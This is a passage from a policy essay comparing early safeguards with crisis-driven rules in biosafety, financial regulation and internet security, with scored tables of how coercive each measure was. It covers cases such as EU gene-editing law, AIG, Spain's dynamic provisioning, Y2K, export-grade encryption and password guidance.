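But the timing fits a political explanation at least as well. The order came more than five years after the pandemic began and less than four months after a change of president. A much stricter policy was due to take effect the next day, and the new administration could have let it. Romano's banking data also suggested that the response to a crisis depends partly on who is in office. Better oversight might not have prevented the suspicion either, since the origin of the virus is still disputed and American rules apply to a Chinese laboratory only through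 the American grants it receives. Weak oversight probably made a blunt order easier to justify without making it inevitable.

The 2026 policy also includes one safeguard against a danger that does not yet exist, a ban on funding the creation of mirror organisms. These hypothetical microbes, built from mirror-image versions of life's molecules, could in theory escape the defenses of every living thing. Huxiu notes that scientists disagree about whether a ban is justified at this stage. Biologists had much the same argument in 1974.

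### European law on genetically modified organisms

Europe's regulation of genetically modified organisms (GMOs) is the standard example of lock-in. The European Community adopted its first law on releasing GMOs in 1990 and replaced it with a stricter one in 2001. No GMO had caused a disaster, but the stricter law was partly a reaction to mad cow disease and other food scares of the 1990s, which had destroyed much of the public's trust in food regulators.

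The 2001 law required a safety assessment and authorization before anyone could release or sell a GMO. It exempted plants altered by older kinds of mutagenesis, such as irradiating seeds to cause random mutations. In 2012 researchers described CRISPR, a tool for changing DNA at a chosen place, which let breeders make a single small change that could also have occurred naturally. In July 2018 the EU's Court of Justice held that the exemption did not cover mutagenesis techniques that had mostly developed since 2001. A plant with one deliberate mutation therefore needed full authorization, even though plants with thousands of random mutations were exempt.

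The European Commission concluded in 2021 that the law was "not fit for the purpose" of regulating some gene-edited plants. The European Union's *Regulation on plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their products* (2026) repeats that finding and explains that inspectors could not reliably enforce the old law, because no laboratory test can distinguish a gene-edited plant from a conventional one with the same DNA.

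Fixing the law took much longer than identifying the problem. The European Commission proposed a new law in July 2023. Negotiators reached a provisional deal on December 4, 2025, after "a long and rocky road" (Wolff, *EU provisionally approves framework for new genomic technique plants from 2028*). Parliament and the Council adopted the regulation on June 17, 2026. It entered into force on July 16, but Shaw (2026) notes that most of it will apply only from July 17, 2028, ten years after the court's ruling.

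The new regulation puts gene-edited plants into two categories. Plants that could also have arisen naturally or through conventional breeding are exempt from the GMO rules once officials have verified that they meet set limits on the size and number of changes. Other gene-edited plants stay under an adapted version of those rules, as do all plants edited to tolerate herbicides or to produce known insecticides. Regnault-Roger, Thibier and Pezzotti point out in *Update on Gene Editing in Agriculture in the EU* that the reform does not cover farm animals or microorganisms, which remain under the old law.

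Not everyone accepts that the old law was a mistake. EUbusiness' *New GMOs* (2026) reported opponents' view that Parliament had "failed to protect farmers, consumers and breeders". The old rules still served a purpose for people who want to know how breeders made their food, or who fear that patents will shut out small breeders. But the EU's own institutions had decided by 2021 that the law was wrong for these plants, and it will still have applied to them for another seven years. In the earlier example with invented numbers, an early rule was worthwhile only if legislators could repeal a mistaken one within about eight years. The EU will have taken ten years from the ruling and sixteen from the description of CRISPR.

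### How coercive each episode was

The table scores each measure from 1 (mild) to 3 (severe) on the six components of coercion. The scores are rough judgments. Adding them up would be misleading because a prison sentence and a short notice period are not interchangeable.

| Episode | Bindingness | Breadth | Penalties | Notice | Official discretion | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientists' moratorium, 1974 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
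| NIH guidelines, 1976 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Cambridge moratorium, 1976 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Select-agent laws, 2001–02 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Gain-of-function pause, 2014 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Review framework, 2017 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Oversight policy, 2024 (replaced) | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Executive order and policy, 2025–26 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| EU law on GMOs, 2001 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

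The heaviest penalties came after the anthrax letters and the pandemic, which supports the claim that crises produce harsher rules. The 2014 pause is a partial exception. It began without warning, but it covered only three viruses, and NIH exempted some projects within months. The accidents that preceded it harmed nobody, so they may have frightened people less. The European law took effect after plenty of notice and still scores high on bindingness, breadth and duration, so a rule written before a disaster can be more coercive over its lifetime than an emergency pause.

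NIH and the EU both wrote rules that their own experts later judged too strict for much of what they covered. NIH could correct its guidelines on its own, but changing the European law required a proposal from the Commission and the agreement of both the Parliament and a qualified majority of national governments. However, the American government controls most of this research through conditions on grants, and the same power that let NIH relax its guidelines in 1978 let a president suspend research in 2025 without a vote in Congress. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposed using that power again to replace the 1976 guidelines with a policy that covers all biohazards while "removing red tape for low-risk research". Comments closed in October, and the draft was still under consideration in November.

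## Financial regulation before and after crashes

Finance has had more crises to study than biosafety, and their costs are better documented. Before the crash of 2008, regulators had rejected one early safeguard, adopted another that partly worked, and written others that made the crash worse. These cases are more informative than Romano's statistics about whether early rules prevent harsher ones later.

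### The inquiry into derivatives

A derivative is a contract whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate or the price of oil. In the 1990s, banks traded huge numbers of them privately instead of on exchanges. On May 7, 1998, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates American futures exchanges, asked whether dealers in this market should hold more capital, keep better records or report their trades, and whether the industry could do some of this itself. The CFTC's paper, *Over-the-Counter Derivatives* (1998), put the main types of contract at $28.7 trillion in face value, two and a half times the total at the end of 1994. The paper changed no rules, and in it the CFTC promised to seek public comment before adopting any new restriction and to apply it only to future contracts.

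This was a very light safeguard, but other officials tried to stop it. Notes from a meeting that April record a worry that the market "could flee to London", according to POGO's *How the Clinton Team Thwarted Effort to Regulate Derivatives*. The teaching case *Lessons Learned?* recounts that Treasury Secretary Robert Rubin and Federal Reserve chairman Alan Greenspan were among those who objected within hours of the release. A statement from the Treasury's Office of Public Affairs (1998) expressed "grave concerns" and raised the prospect of legislation. The statement's main concern was legal uncertainty, which was reasonable because American law generally banned futures contracts traded off an exchange. If these contracts turned out to be futures, the losing side might refuse to pay.

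In 1998, Congress considered a bill to restrain the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC). In *Testimony of Brooksley Born* (1998), the agency's chairperson told a House committee that the bill would prevent it from acting even in an emergency. Two months later, Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund with enormous derivatives positions, nearly collapsed, and the Federal Reserve Bank of New York organized a rescue by the fund's creditors. Congress responded by temporarily barring the CFTC from making new rules. In December 2000, it passed the Commodity Futures Modernization Act, which removed most privately traded derivatives from the agency's oversight. Greenberger (2010), who ran the CFTC's trading and markets division in 1998, traces the act to a 1999 report by the president's advisers on financial markets. The near-collapse thus led to less regulation, perhaps because private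 firms paid for the rescue and the public barely noticed.

The insurer AIG used this freedom to sell credit default swaps, contracts that pay out if a bond or loan defaults. By the end of 2007, its swaps covered more than $500 billion of assets, including $78 billion of securities built mostly from property loans. When those securities lost value, the buyers of the swaps demanded collateral that AIG could not supply. On September 16, 2008, the Federal Reserve agreed to lend it $85 billion, and the government took a stake of almost 80% in the company. According to Insurance Journal (2011), the official inquiry into the crisis blamed AIG's poor risk management and the deregulation of derivatives, and found that the deregulation had also kept state insurance regulators from supervising the swaps.

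The CFTC's inquiry might not have saved AIG. *AIG in Hindsight* (McDonald and Paulson 2015) found that the company lost more than $30 billion on credit default swaps, but also at least $21 billion from lending out its life insurers' securities and investing the cash in mortgage bonds. State regulators already supervised those insurers, so about two-fifths of these losses arose where rules were in force. Credit default swaps were also still rare in 1998, and nobody knows what rules the CFTC would have written. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's verdict was partisan, with all four Republican appointees dissenting, and the former CFTC chairperson was one of its members (Born 2013). Still, a duty to post collateral from the start would have made AIG's bet much more expensive, and a duty to report it might have warned others.

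The Dodd-Frank Act of July 2010 made mandatory many of the measures the CFTC had asked about in 1998. Standard swaps had to go through a clearinghouse, a middleman that collects collateral from both sides and pays if one of them fails. Dealers had to report their trades. The CFTC's chairman wrote that the bill would bring "much-needed comprehensive regulation" for the first time (Gensler (2010), in *Statement of Gary Gensler*). Officials had rejected a mild inquiry and got a much stricter law twelve years later, which fits the case for acting early. But the swap rules were phased in, whereas the takeover of AIG came without notice. The first clearing requirement took effect in March 2013, and swaps signed before the act were exempt if the parties reported them.

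### Spain's buffer

Spain's central bank did act early. Under the accounting rules of the time, banks mostly recorded losses once loans had gone bad, so their profits looked best just before a crash. In July 2000, the Bank of Spain introduced dynamic provisioning, which made banks set money aside in good years for losses that had not yet appeared. Trucharte and Saurina, in *Spanish Dynamic Provisions*, give the formula, which in simplified form is

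$$\text{amount set aside} = \alpha\,\Delta C + (\beta C - S).$$

Here $C$ is the bank's stock of loans, $\Delta C$ is its growth over the period, and $S$ is what the bank sets aside for loans that have already gone bad. For ordinary business loans, $\alpha$ was 1.8% and $\beta$ was 0.65%. If a bank's loans grow from €90 billion to €100 billion in a boom year, when $S$ is only €0.1 billion, the bank must put €0.73 billion into the fund. If its loans then stay at €100 billion in a later slump and $S$ rises to €2 billion, the formula gives minus €1.35 billion, so the bank takes €1.35 billion out of the fund. If the fund holds enough, bad loans reduce that year's profit by €0.65 billion instead of €2 billion.

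The rule was fairly expensive, taking 15–20% of banks' pre-provision profits during the boom. By the end of 2007 the fund held almost €26 billion, or 0.9% of the banks' total assets.

The best evidence on its effects comes from Jiménez, Ongena and colleagues (2017), in *Macroprudential policy, countercyclical bank capital buffers and credit supply*. Many Spanish firms borrowed from several banks, so the economists could compare how much credit the same firm got from banks with larger and smaller buffers. In the crisis, an extra percentage point of buffer raised the supply of credit to firms by 9 percentage points, employment at those firms by 6 points and their chance of survival by 1 point. The average buffer was less than one percentage point, though, so an extra point is a big difference. The employment figure may also be fragile, since Jiménez and colleagues had put it at 2.7 points in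 a 2012 draft.

The rule did much less to restrain the boom. Banks that had to set aside more money lent less, but the 2012 draft found that firms soon replaced the missing credit by borrowing elsewhere. Total bank credit in Spain rose from €559 billion in 2000 to €1,760 billion in 2007, and lending to property companies grew more than sixfold. *The 2008–14 banking crisis in Spain* (Baudino, Herrera and Restoy, 2023) explains that the central bank had based the formula on an earlier credit cycle, whose worst recession was far milder than the one that began in 2008. The formula also did not address the weaknesses of the savings banks, which made many of the worst loans, had no shareholders and were open to political influence.

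The crisis eventually cost the state and the banking industry about €80 billion, roughly three times the size of the fund. Real Instituto Elcano (2021) puts the banks' total need for capital at around €150 billion. Trucharte and Saurina, who worked at the Bank of Spain, estimate that the weakest banks' buffers saved taxpayers about €7 billion.

Spain's early rule therefore reduced the damage, but the country still faced a harsh response. In 2012 the government needed a European rescue with strict conditions. Weak banks had to shrink and hand over their property assets, and the savings banks had to become regular commercial banks. Holders of the weak banks' riskier debt, mostly ordinary savers, took losses. A larger buffer might have prevented some of this, but a central bank that demanded one in 2000 would have had to justify it with data from a much calmer period.

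### The short-selling bans

Short sellers borrow shares and sell them, hoping to buy them back later at a lower price. In September 2008, after the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed, many regulators blamed short sellers for the falling prices of bank shares. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) banned short sales of financial stocks on September 19, with no notice, and lifted the ban on October 8. Other countries also imposed bans. By the start of October, bans covered almost a third of the stocks that Beber and Pagano (2009) examined in *Short-Selling Bans around the World*.

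Beber and Pagano's data covered 16,491 stocks in 30 countries from January 2008 to June 2009. Because governments imposed different short-selling bans on different stocks at different times, they could separate the effect of the bans from that of the crisis fairly well. They looked mainly at the bid-ask spread, the gap between the prices at which investors can buy and sell a share. A wider spread makes trading more expensive. For American stocks under the ban, the median spread rose by 243%, compared with 54% for other American stocks.

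The estimated effect depends on the method. Across all countries, the strictest bans were associated with an increase of about 2 percentage points in the bid-ask spread, which averaged 4%. When Beber and Pagano used only countries that had banned short sales of financial stocks alone, and allowed for daily changes that affected every stock, the increase was about half a percentage point. Trading became more expensive in every version of the analysis. The bans also made prices slower to reflect bad news.

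The bans also failed in their purpose of holding up share prices, except possibly in the United States, where the government announced its plan to rescue the banks at about the same time. That December, the SEC's chairman, Christopher Cox, said the commission "would not do it again".

Some regulators also made short sellers disclose large positions. Beber and Pagano found that disclosure was associated with narrower spreads, perhaps because short sellers traded less aggressively when the authorities could see their positions. This light-touch rule did better than an emergency ban in the same markets and months.

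The American ban lasted less than three weeks, but regulators elsewhere did not learn much from it. About a fifth of the stocks in the study were still under a milder form of ban in June 2009. Several European countries banned short sales again in 2011 and in March 2020, when the pandemic reached them, so even an emergency measure that ends quickly can be used repeatedly.

### Section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act

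Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in July 2002, after accounting frauds destroyed the energy company Enron and the telephone company WorldCom. Section 404 requires a public company's managers to assess its internal controls, the checks meant to keep its accounts accurate. It also requires an outside auditor to report on that assessment.

In 2003 the SEC forecast that the Sarbanes-Oxley Act's requirement for managers to assess their company's financial controls would cost about $91,000 per company each year. A 2005 survey of 217 large companies found that they had spent an average of $4.4 million each on compliance in the first year. Comparing the two figures exaggerates the SEC's error, because the forecast left out auditors' fees and covered companies of all sizes. But those fees made up only about $1.3 million of the total, so the large companies still spent about $3.1 million each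 on the rest, far more than the forecast.

Congress's haste explains only part of this. Coffee (2018), in *The retreat from systemic risk regulation*, notes that the statute required auditors only to "attest to and report on" the managers' assessment. The new regulator of auditors turned this into a full audit of the controls in 2004, long after the panic had passed, and adopted a lighter standard in 2007. Congress permanently exempted the smallest companies from the auditor's report in 2010 and gave many newly listed ones a temporary exemption in 2012.

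Later studies found that companies that fixed weaknesses in their controls could raise money more cheaply afterward. The GAO reported in 2013 that exempt companies generally had to correct their published accounts more often than companies that paid for the auditor's report. For small companies, however, the costs may have exceeded the benefits. The economist Peter Iliev compared companies just above and below the size at which section 404 first applied. He found that compliance led companies to report profits more cautiously but reduced their market value overall.

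In *Regulating in the Dark and a Postscript Assessment of the Iron Law*, Romano treats the act as a failure. Its main provisions were old proposals with little research behind them, and Congress took eight years to exempt even the smallest firms. Coffee cites the same exemptions as evidence that legislators fix overregulation quickly, so the two disagree mostly about what counts as quick.

### Early rules that made the crash worse

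In 1988 the central banks of the leading economies agreed in Basel, Switzerland, that banks must hold capital equal to 8% of their assets, after multiplying each asset by a risk weight. Capital is money from shareholders and profits that can absorb losses. The agreement followed earlier banking troubles, but regulators set the weights long before the mortgage and government debt crises that exposed their flaws.

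| $100 of this asset | Risk weight | Capital needed |
|---|---|---|
| Business loans | 100% | $8.00 |
| Home mortgages | 50% | $4.00 |
| Top-rated mortgage securities (US rule from 2002) | 20% | $1.60 |
| Bonds of rich countries' governments | 0% | $0 |

The risk weights influenced what banks bought. With $8 of capital, a bank could hold $100 of business loans or $500 of top-rated mortgage securities. If, after borrowing costs, the loans earned 2% and the securities 0.6%, the bank would make $2 on the loans or $3 on the securities. The lower risk weight therefore gave it a reason to prefer the asset that earned less per dollar. But a loss of only 1.6% on the securities would wipe out its capital, compared with 8% on the loans.

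Banks could also hold less capital against the same home loans without changing the risks in the system much. A bank needed $4 of capital for every $100 of mortgages it held. If it sold the mortgages to be packaged into securities, other banks that bought the top-rated portions needed only $1.60 for every $100 they bought.

A security's credit rating determined whether it got the low weight. Regulators had already written ratings into their rules. In 1975 the SEC let securities firms hold less capital against bonds that had high ratings from "nationally recognized" agencies. This seemed sensible, because the agencies had long experience with ordinary bonds and the SEC did not. Other regulators later did the same for money-market funds, savings institutions and eventually banks, so sellers in effect needed a high rating to reach these buyers. The sellers paid for the ratings and could choose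 the agency. The SEC recognized so few agencies that mergers had left only three by the end of 2000. Banks learned to design mortgage securities that would just qualify for the top rating. Moody's later downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities to which it had given its top rating in 2006.

The weights also affected AIG. The company reported that it sold most of its credit default swaps, by value, to banks, mainly in Europe, that wanted to reduce the capital they had to hold. These swaps show how much business the rule created, though the swaps that nearly ruined AIG were different ones.

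The zero weight for government bonds, which regulators had adopted calmly in 1988, contributed to some of the most coercive emergency measures in modern European banking. European banks held Greek government debt without any capital behind it, and in 2012 Greece cut the face value of its privately held bonds by more than half. The losses helped ruin the two largest banks in Cyprus. In March 2013, the Cypriot authorities closed all the country's banks for almost two weeks, took much of the money in large accounts at those two banks and restricted transfers abroad for two years.

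These rules explain only part of the crash. Canada applied the same risk weights and none of its major banks failed, so supervision and lending standards mattered too. Cheap credit would have inflated house prices under any set of weights. But the rules made thousands of banks treat the same assets as safe, so when regulators misjudged those assets, all those banks did too. Romano criticizes the Basel agreements for this and argues that international regulators unintentionally added to the danger.

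Both mistakes lasted a long time. Dodd-Frank required American agencies to stop relying on credit ratings, and the SEC did not remove them from its capital rule for securities firms until the end of 2013, 38 years after adding them.

### Coffee's cycle of reform and erosion

John Coffee, a law professor at Columbia, thinks the persistence of bad rules is the lesser problem. In *The Political Economy of Dodd-Frank*, he argues that investors are too numerous and scattered to organize, while banks are few and rich and have a lot at stake, so banks win most contests over regulation. A crash briefly makes the public angry enough for ambitious politicians to pass a reform. Then public attention moves on, and the industry wears the reform down through weak rules, weak enforcement and repeal. Coffee calls this the "Regulatory Sine Curve". If he is right, a crisis may be the only chance to protect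 investors, and the main danger afterward is that the reform will be weakened.

Parliament passed the Bubble Act, which restricted the formation of companies in Britain, in June 1720, before the South Sea Company's shares collapsed that September. Coffee traces the pattern to this act but wrongly describes it as Parliament's angry reaction to the collapse. Coffee also notes that the company supported the act because it wanted to eliminate competitors. The act, which stayed in force for more than a century, is therefore a better example of an early rule that served an industry leader.

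Dodd-Frank fits the theory better. The law ordered regulators to limit bankers' incentive pay, but by 2018 they had drafted rules without adopting any. Until May 2018, banks with at least $50 billion in assets automatically faced the strictest supervision. Congress then raised the threshold to $250 billion. Coffee thought the old threshold had probably been too low and the new one might be too high.

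Silicon Valley Bank had $209 billion in assets when it failed in March 2023. Its chief executive had urged Congress in 2015 to raise the asset threshold for stricter rules, much as Coffee would expect. The bank had put its customers' deposits into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose. Customers withdrew $42 billion in a single day. In its own review, the Federal Reserve blamed the bank's managers first, but it also found that looser rules and softer supervision had contributed. It estimated that under the earlier rules the bank would have been 9% short of the required liquid assets in December 2022, a shortfall that could have forced the bank to act sooner.

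The old rules might still have missed the main problem. The Federal Reserve's stress tests at the time assumed that interest rates would fall in a crisis. Most of the bank's bonds also carried low risk weights because they had government backing, and the weights measured the risk of default but not the risk of rising rates. The bank's failure therefore came partly from the weakening of a crisis law and partly from an older mistake that nobody had fixed.

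Later events support Coffee more strongly. Three of the four largest bank failures in American history, by assets, happened that spring, yet Congress passed no major banking law in the next two years. In July 2023, regulators proposed raising capital requirements for large banks by about 16%. The banks campaigned against the plan, and in September 2024 the Federal Reserve's head of supervision offered to reduce the increase to 9% for the very largest. Regulators adopted neither version. In November 2025, they relaxed another capital rule, the enhanced supplementary leverage ratio, with effect from April 2026. That rule ignores risk weights, so it is a backstop in case the weights are wrong. Regulators said it had discouraged banks from trading safe government bonds. The change cut the capital required of the largest banking groups by less than 2%, but of their bank subsidiaries by much more.

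Coffee also argued in 2018 that Europe was slower than the United States both to adopt reforms and to retreat from them, because no single party can take control of the EU. That contrast has weakened, since the EU has twice postponed its stricter capital rules for banks' trading, most recently to January 2027, partly because the United States had not adopted its own version.

Coffee's cycle and Higgs's ratchet both describe a partial retreat, so they conflict less than they appear to. Coffee says Dodd-Frank has been "significantly crippled" but the surviving rules are an improvement on what came before. He and Higgs disagree about whether what survives is a burden or a protection. Romano's counts of banking regulations stop in 2012, before most of the retreat, so they don't measure how far it went.

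Who benefits from a rule may better explain how long it lasts. Organized firms disliked Dodd-Frank's threshold and the leverage rule, and both weakened within about fifteen years. The credit-rating rule enriched the agencies and saved banks capital, and it lasted almost four decades. These are only a few cases, but they suggest that useful early safeguards may decay because nobody outside the industry is watching, while mistaken ones may survive because somebody profits from them. Romano proposes making legislators review crisis laws on a fixed date. Coffee objects that the industry would dominate the review, and Romano replies that a public review would at least make the industry's influence easier to see (The Regulatory Review's *Improving Crisis-driven Financial Regulation*).

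### How coercive the financial measures were

This table uses the same rough scale as the one for biosafety, from 1 (mild) to 3 (severe).

| Episode | Bindingness | Breadth | Penalties | Notice | Official discretion | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal use of credit ratings, 1975 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Basel risk weights, 1988 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| CFTC inquiry, 1998 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
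| Spanish provisioning, 2000 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Sarbanes-Oxley section 404, 2002 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Takeover of AIG, 2008 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| US short-selling ban, 2008 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Dodd-Frank clearing rules, 2010 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Spanish bank rescue, 2012 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 |

AIG gets a 2 for bindingness because its directors could have refused the loan, although the alternative was bankruptcy.

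The laws passed after crises look much more like the early rules than like the emergency measures. Sarbanes-Oxley, Dodd-Frank and the Basel weights all applied to a great many firms, had no end date and gave firms years to prepare. The actions of September 2008 left no time to prepare and, in AIG's case, gave officials enormous discretion. An early safeguard that prevents a crash would spare firms that kind of treatment, but it would do less to spare them permanent rules, because it would itself be a permanent rule.

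## Internet security rules, voluntary and imposed

Governments left internet security mostly alone for decades while they regulated banks closely. They usually relied on advice, shared information and promises by companies, though some of these measures later became law. Some crises therefore led to almost no coercion, and a few early rules caused trouble long after anyone wanted them.

### The Morris worm

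On November 2, 1988, Cornell graduate student Robert Tappan Morris released a worm, a program that copies itself from one computer to another. GAO's *Computer Security* (1989) reports that it infected up to 6,000 computers within hours and disrupted most of the country's major research centers. University experts removed it from most sites within two days. It did no permanent damage, but a few changes could have made it far more destructive.

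The official response was mild. Experts met six days later to review what had happened and, according to Lawrence Castro, a government research chief, agreed unanimously on a list of recommendations. The first was a center where managers of computer sites could report problems and get solutions. The Defense Department's research agency, DARPA, formed the Computer Emergency Response Team at Carnegie Mellon University to do this. The team could warn and advise people but had no power to give orders. Congress passed no law on network security. Prosecutors charged Morris under a 1986 computer fraud law, and the court sentenced him to probation, a fine and community service.

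This is a clear exception to the pattern in Romano's banking data, where crises led to heavier laws. One likely reason is that the worm wasted people's time but hurt nobody. The laboratory accidents of 2014 harmed nobody either, and the pause that followed was also fairly limited. The worm's victims were also the people best able to fix the problem, and they had mostly fixed it before Congress could react.

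### The year-2000 fault

Many old computer programs stored years as two digits, so in 2000 they might have read "00" as 1900. People feared failures in banks, power grids and air traffic control, but unlike with most dangers, they knew the date in advance.

The government did little to force companies to fix their systems before 2000. The Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem's *Y2K Aftermath* (2000) explains that there was too little time to impose regulation, except in industries such as finance that already had regulators. But companies were afraid to tell each other what they had found, because they might be sued if a statement turned out to be wrong.

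Congress addressed this fear in the *Year 2000 Information and Readiness Disclosure Act* (1998). Anyone who sued over a false statement about a company's readiness had to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that the company knew it was false, meant to deceive or was reckless. Competitors could also work together on repairs without breaking antitrust law. Regulators kept their powers, and both protections covered only what companies did or said before a date in July 2001. Although people who relied on an honest but careless statement lost some of their right to sue, the law was a safeguard that reduced coercion of companies from the start.

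The United States spent about $100 billion preparing for Y2K, and almost nothing serious went wrong. Many people concluded that the danger had never been real. The committee thought the spending was justified, but the economist John Quiggin argued in *The Y2K Scare* (2005) that most of it was wasted.

A quiet New Year in the United States can't settle this, because it would have followed either from successful repairs or from a harmless fault. Suppose someone thought beforehand that there was a 50% chance that the fault was serious, and that if it was, the repairs had a 95% chance of preventing trouble. After a quiet New Year, the chance that the fault was serious would be

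$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.95}{0.5 \times 0.95 + 0.5 \times 1} \approx 0.49,$$

which is almost the same as before.

Countries that made few repairs provide better evidence of whether the Y2K fault was serious. If a serious fault would have given such a country only a 10% chance of a quiet New Year, then a quiet one there reduces the probability that the fault was serious from 50% to 9%. Quiggin relies on this comparison. Italy's official committee on the fault first met in February 1999, and Italy repaired only critical systems. American and Australian officials announced plans to evacuate most of their embassy staff from some unprepared countries, but those countries had few problems.

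The Senate committee admitted that the results abroad were somewhat surprising. It suggested that other countries had done more repairs in the last two months of 1999 than observers realized, had borrowed American tools and had switched some systems to manual operation. If these advantages gave an apparently unprepared country a 60% chance of a quiet New Year despite a serious fault, the 50% probability that the fault was serious falls only to about 38%. Quiggin replies that if copying others late worked so well, Australia should have done the same.

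Quiggin's evidence from small businesses is harder to dismiss. Many of them, even in the United States, had prepared little for the Y2K bug, and they easily fixed the faults that appeared. In late 1998 and early 1999, experts expected 2–3% of the chips inside machines such as elevators to fail, but tests at the end of 1999 put the figure at 0.001%. The bug was probably a real danger to some large, old systems, but much of the money spent checking everything else was wasted.

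Quiggin also explains why managers might overspend. A manager who proposed fixing things only when they broke would get little credit for the savings but a lot of blame for any failure. Checking everything protected a manager from blame, because a quiet New Year would look like success. Regulators who write early safeguards face similar incentives. There was also little incentive to learn from the episode afterward. The Australian government's 17-page report on its program did not try to compare costs and benefits, and the Senate committee noted that companies had no reason to publicize the faults they found. A record of those faults would have shown which repairs were necessary.

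### Weak encryption for export

In the 1990s, the United States restricted exports of strong encryption so that its intelligence agencies could keep reading foreign messages. Software that American companies sold abroad generally had to use short keys, the secret numbers that protect a message. Many companies built both strong encryption and weaker "export-grade" encryption into the same product so that it could communicate with customers everywhere.

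The government corrected this rule fairly quickly. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls*, officials relaxed the limits in 1998 and issued much looser regulations in January 2000. But the weak encryption stayed in the software because removing it might have cut off old customers and leaving it in seemed harmless.

In 2015, researchers announced two attacks that exploited this weak encryption, FREAK and Logjam. In both, an attacker positioned between a user and a website could trick them into using the weak encryption and then break it. Threatpost (2016) put the cost of breaking a website's key through FREAK at around $100. Durumeric, Adrian and colleagues (2015) scanned the internet daily to count the servers that still accepted the type of weak encryption FREAK exploited.

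| Servers with encrypted connections | Accepted weak encryption on March 3, 2015 | About a week later |
|---|---|---|
| At the million most popular domain names | 9.6% | 8.5% |
| With certificates that browsers trust | 36.7% | 6.5% |
| All | 26.3% | 11.8% |

The servers at risk included those of the National Security Agency, the White House and the FBI's tip site, according to Matthew Green's *Attack of the week* (2015). *Imperfect Forward Secrecy* (Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues, 2019) found that Logjam affected 8.4% of the most popular encrypted sites.

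The export rule rested on the assumption that only the NSA would have enough computing power to break the short keys. Adrian and colleagues point out that two decades of better algorithms and faster computers made this false. Any rule that bases a technical limit on current computing power could fail in the same way.

Officials had loosened the limits within a decade, but the code remained in products and its effects lasted another fifteen years. A sunset clause would not have helped, because ending the rule would not have removed the code. How quickly people fixed the problem depended on how many of them had to act. Green thought that most of the servers with trusted certificates that accepted weak encryption belonged to a few large content delivery companies, which would explain why the figure for those servers fell so fast. The most popular domains had many separate owners, and the share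 of them that accepted weak encryption barely changed in the first week.

### Password advice

Some mistaken rules spread even though few people had to follow them. In December 2003, the White House budget office told federal agencies to check the identity of people using their online services and asked the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) for technical guidance. Burr, Polk and Dodson (2004) drafted *Recommendation for Electronic Authentication* the next month. NIST had issued the finished guideline by August 2004 (NIST, 2004), although newspapers often date it to 2003.

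*Why Your 'Strong' Password Isn't That Strong* (Reilly, 2017) reports that an appendix recommended passwords with a mixture of letters, numbers and special characters, and advised people to change them every 90 days. The appendix was meant for federal agencies, but companies around the world copied it. Its main author, Bill Burr, looked for data on real passwords but found none he could use. He was also under pressure to finish, according to The Week's *The man responsible for most of your password headaches was wrong*. There had been no crisis, so rules written in calm times are not necessarily careful.

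People don't choose passwords at random, as the advice assumed they did. A person who has to include three digits often adds "123" to the end, and one who has to change a password every few months usually makes a small, predictable change. Attackers know these habits. It would have been better to ask for longer passwords. There are about $94^8 \approx 6 \times 10^{15}$ possible eight-character passwords drawn from the 94 characters on a keyboard, but $26^{15} \approx 1.7 \times 10^{21}$ passwords of fifteen lowercase letters, about 275,000 times as many. People don't choose long passwords at random either, but a phrase of several words is easier to remember than a string of symbols.

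Britain's cybersecurity agency changed its password advice in 2015, and NIST largely followed that advice when it rewrote its own guideline in June 2017, according to the blog Bentham's Gaze. In the 2017 version, NIST said that organizations *should not* require special characters or regular password changes. In the next version, completed in 2025, it changed this to *shall not*, with an exception for password changes when there is evidence that someone has stolen the password. A draft of that version recommended passwords of at least fifteen characters, as Schneier notes in *NIST Recommends Some Common-Sense Password Rules*.

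The original advice lasted thirteen years, even though NIST could have changed it at any time without Congress. By then other organizations had written it into contracts, audits and software. In 2024, for example, the payment card industry's security standard still listed 90-day password changes as one option for some accounts. Burr told the Wall Street Journal that he regretted much of what he had done. The main harm was wasted time and somewhat weaker passwords, so the episode shows how errors spread better than it shows how much harm they can do.

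### Connected devices

In 2016, a program called Mirai took over hundreds of thousands of internet-connected cameras, video recorders and routers by trying a short list of factory-set passwords. That October, attackers used such devices to flood Dyn, a company that helped direct internet traffic, making Twitter, Netflix and many other sites unreachable for hours.

Britain responded in October 2018 with a voluntary code of thirteen guidelines for makers of consumer devices. The first three were to stop using default passwords, give people a way to report security flaws and keep software updated. Two companies, HP and Centrica Hive, publicly committed to the code at its launch.

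Few other device makers changed quickly. Surveys by the IoT Security Foundation, an industry body, found that about one in ten had a public way to report flaws in 2018, and only about one in four had one by 2022. Setting one up was one of the code's cheapest recommendations to follow, since a company needed little more than a web page and someone to read the messages.

The companies had little reason to act. A camera that joined an attack on Dyn usually kept working, so its owner noticed nothing and the manufacturer lost no sales. Responsible Care had a similar weakness with routine pollution. Buyers couldn't tell a secure camera from an insecure one. The threat of a law did not give companies a stronger reason to act, although the government began consulting on one only seven months after publishing the code. In the model by Maxwell and colleagues, an industry can prevent a law by restraining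 itself. But a single manufacturer that followed the British code would have paid the full cost without preventing the law, because its competitors could have ignored the code.

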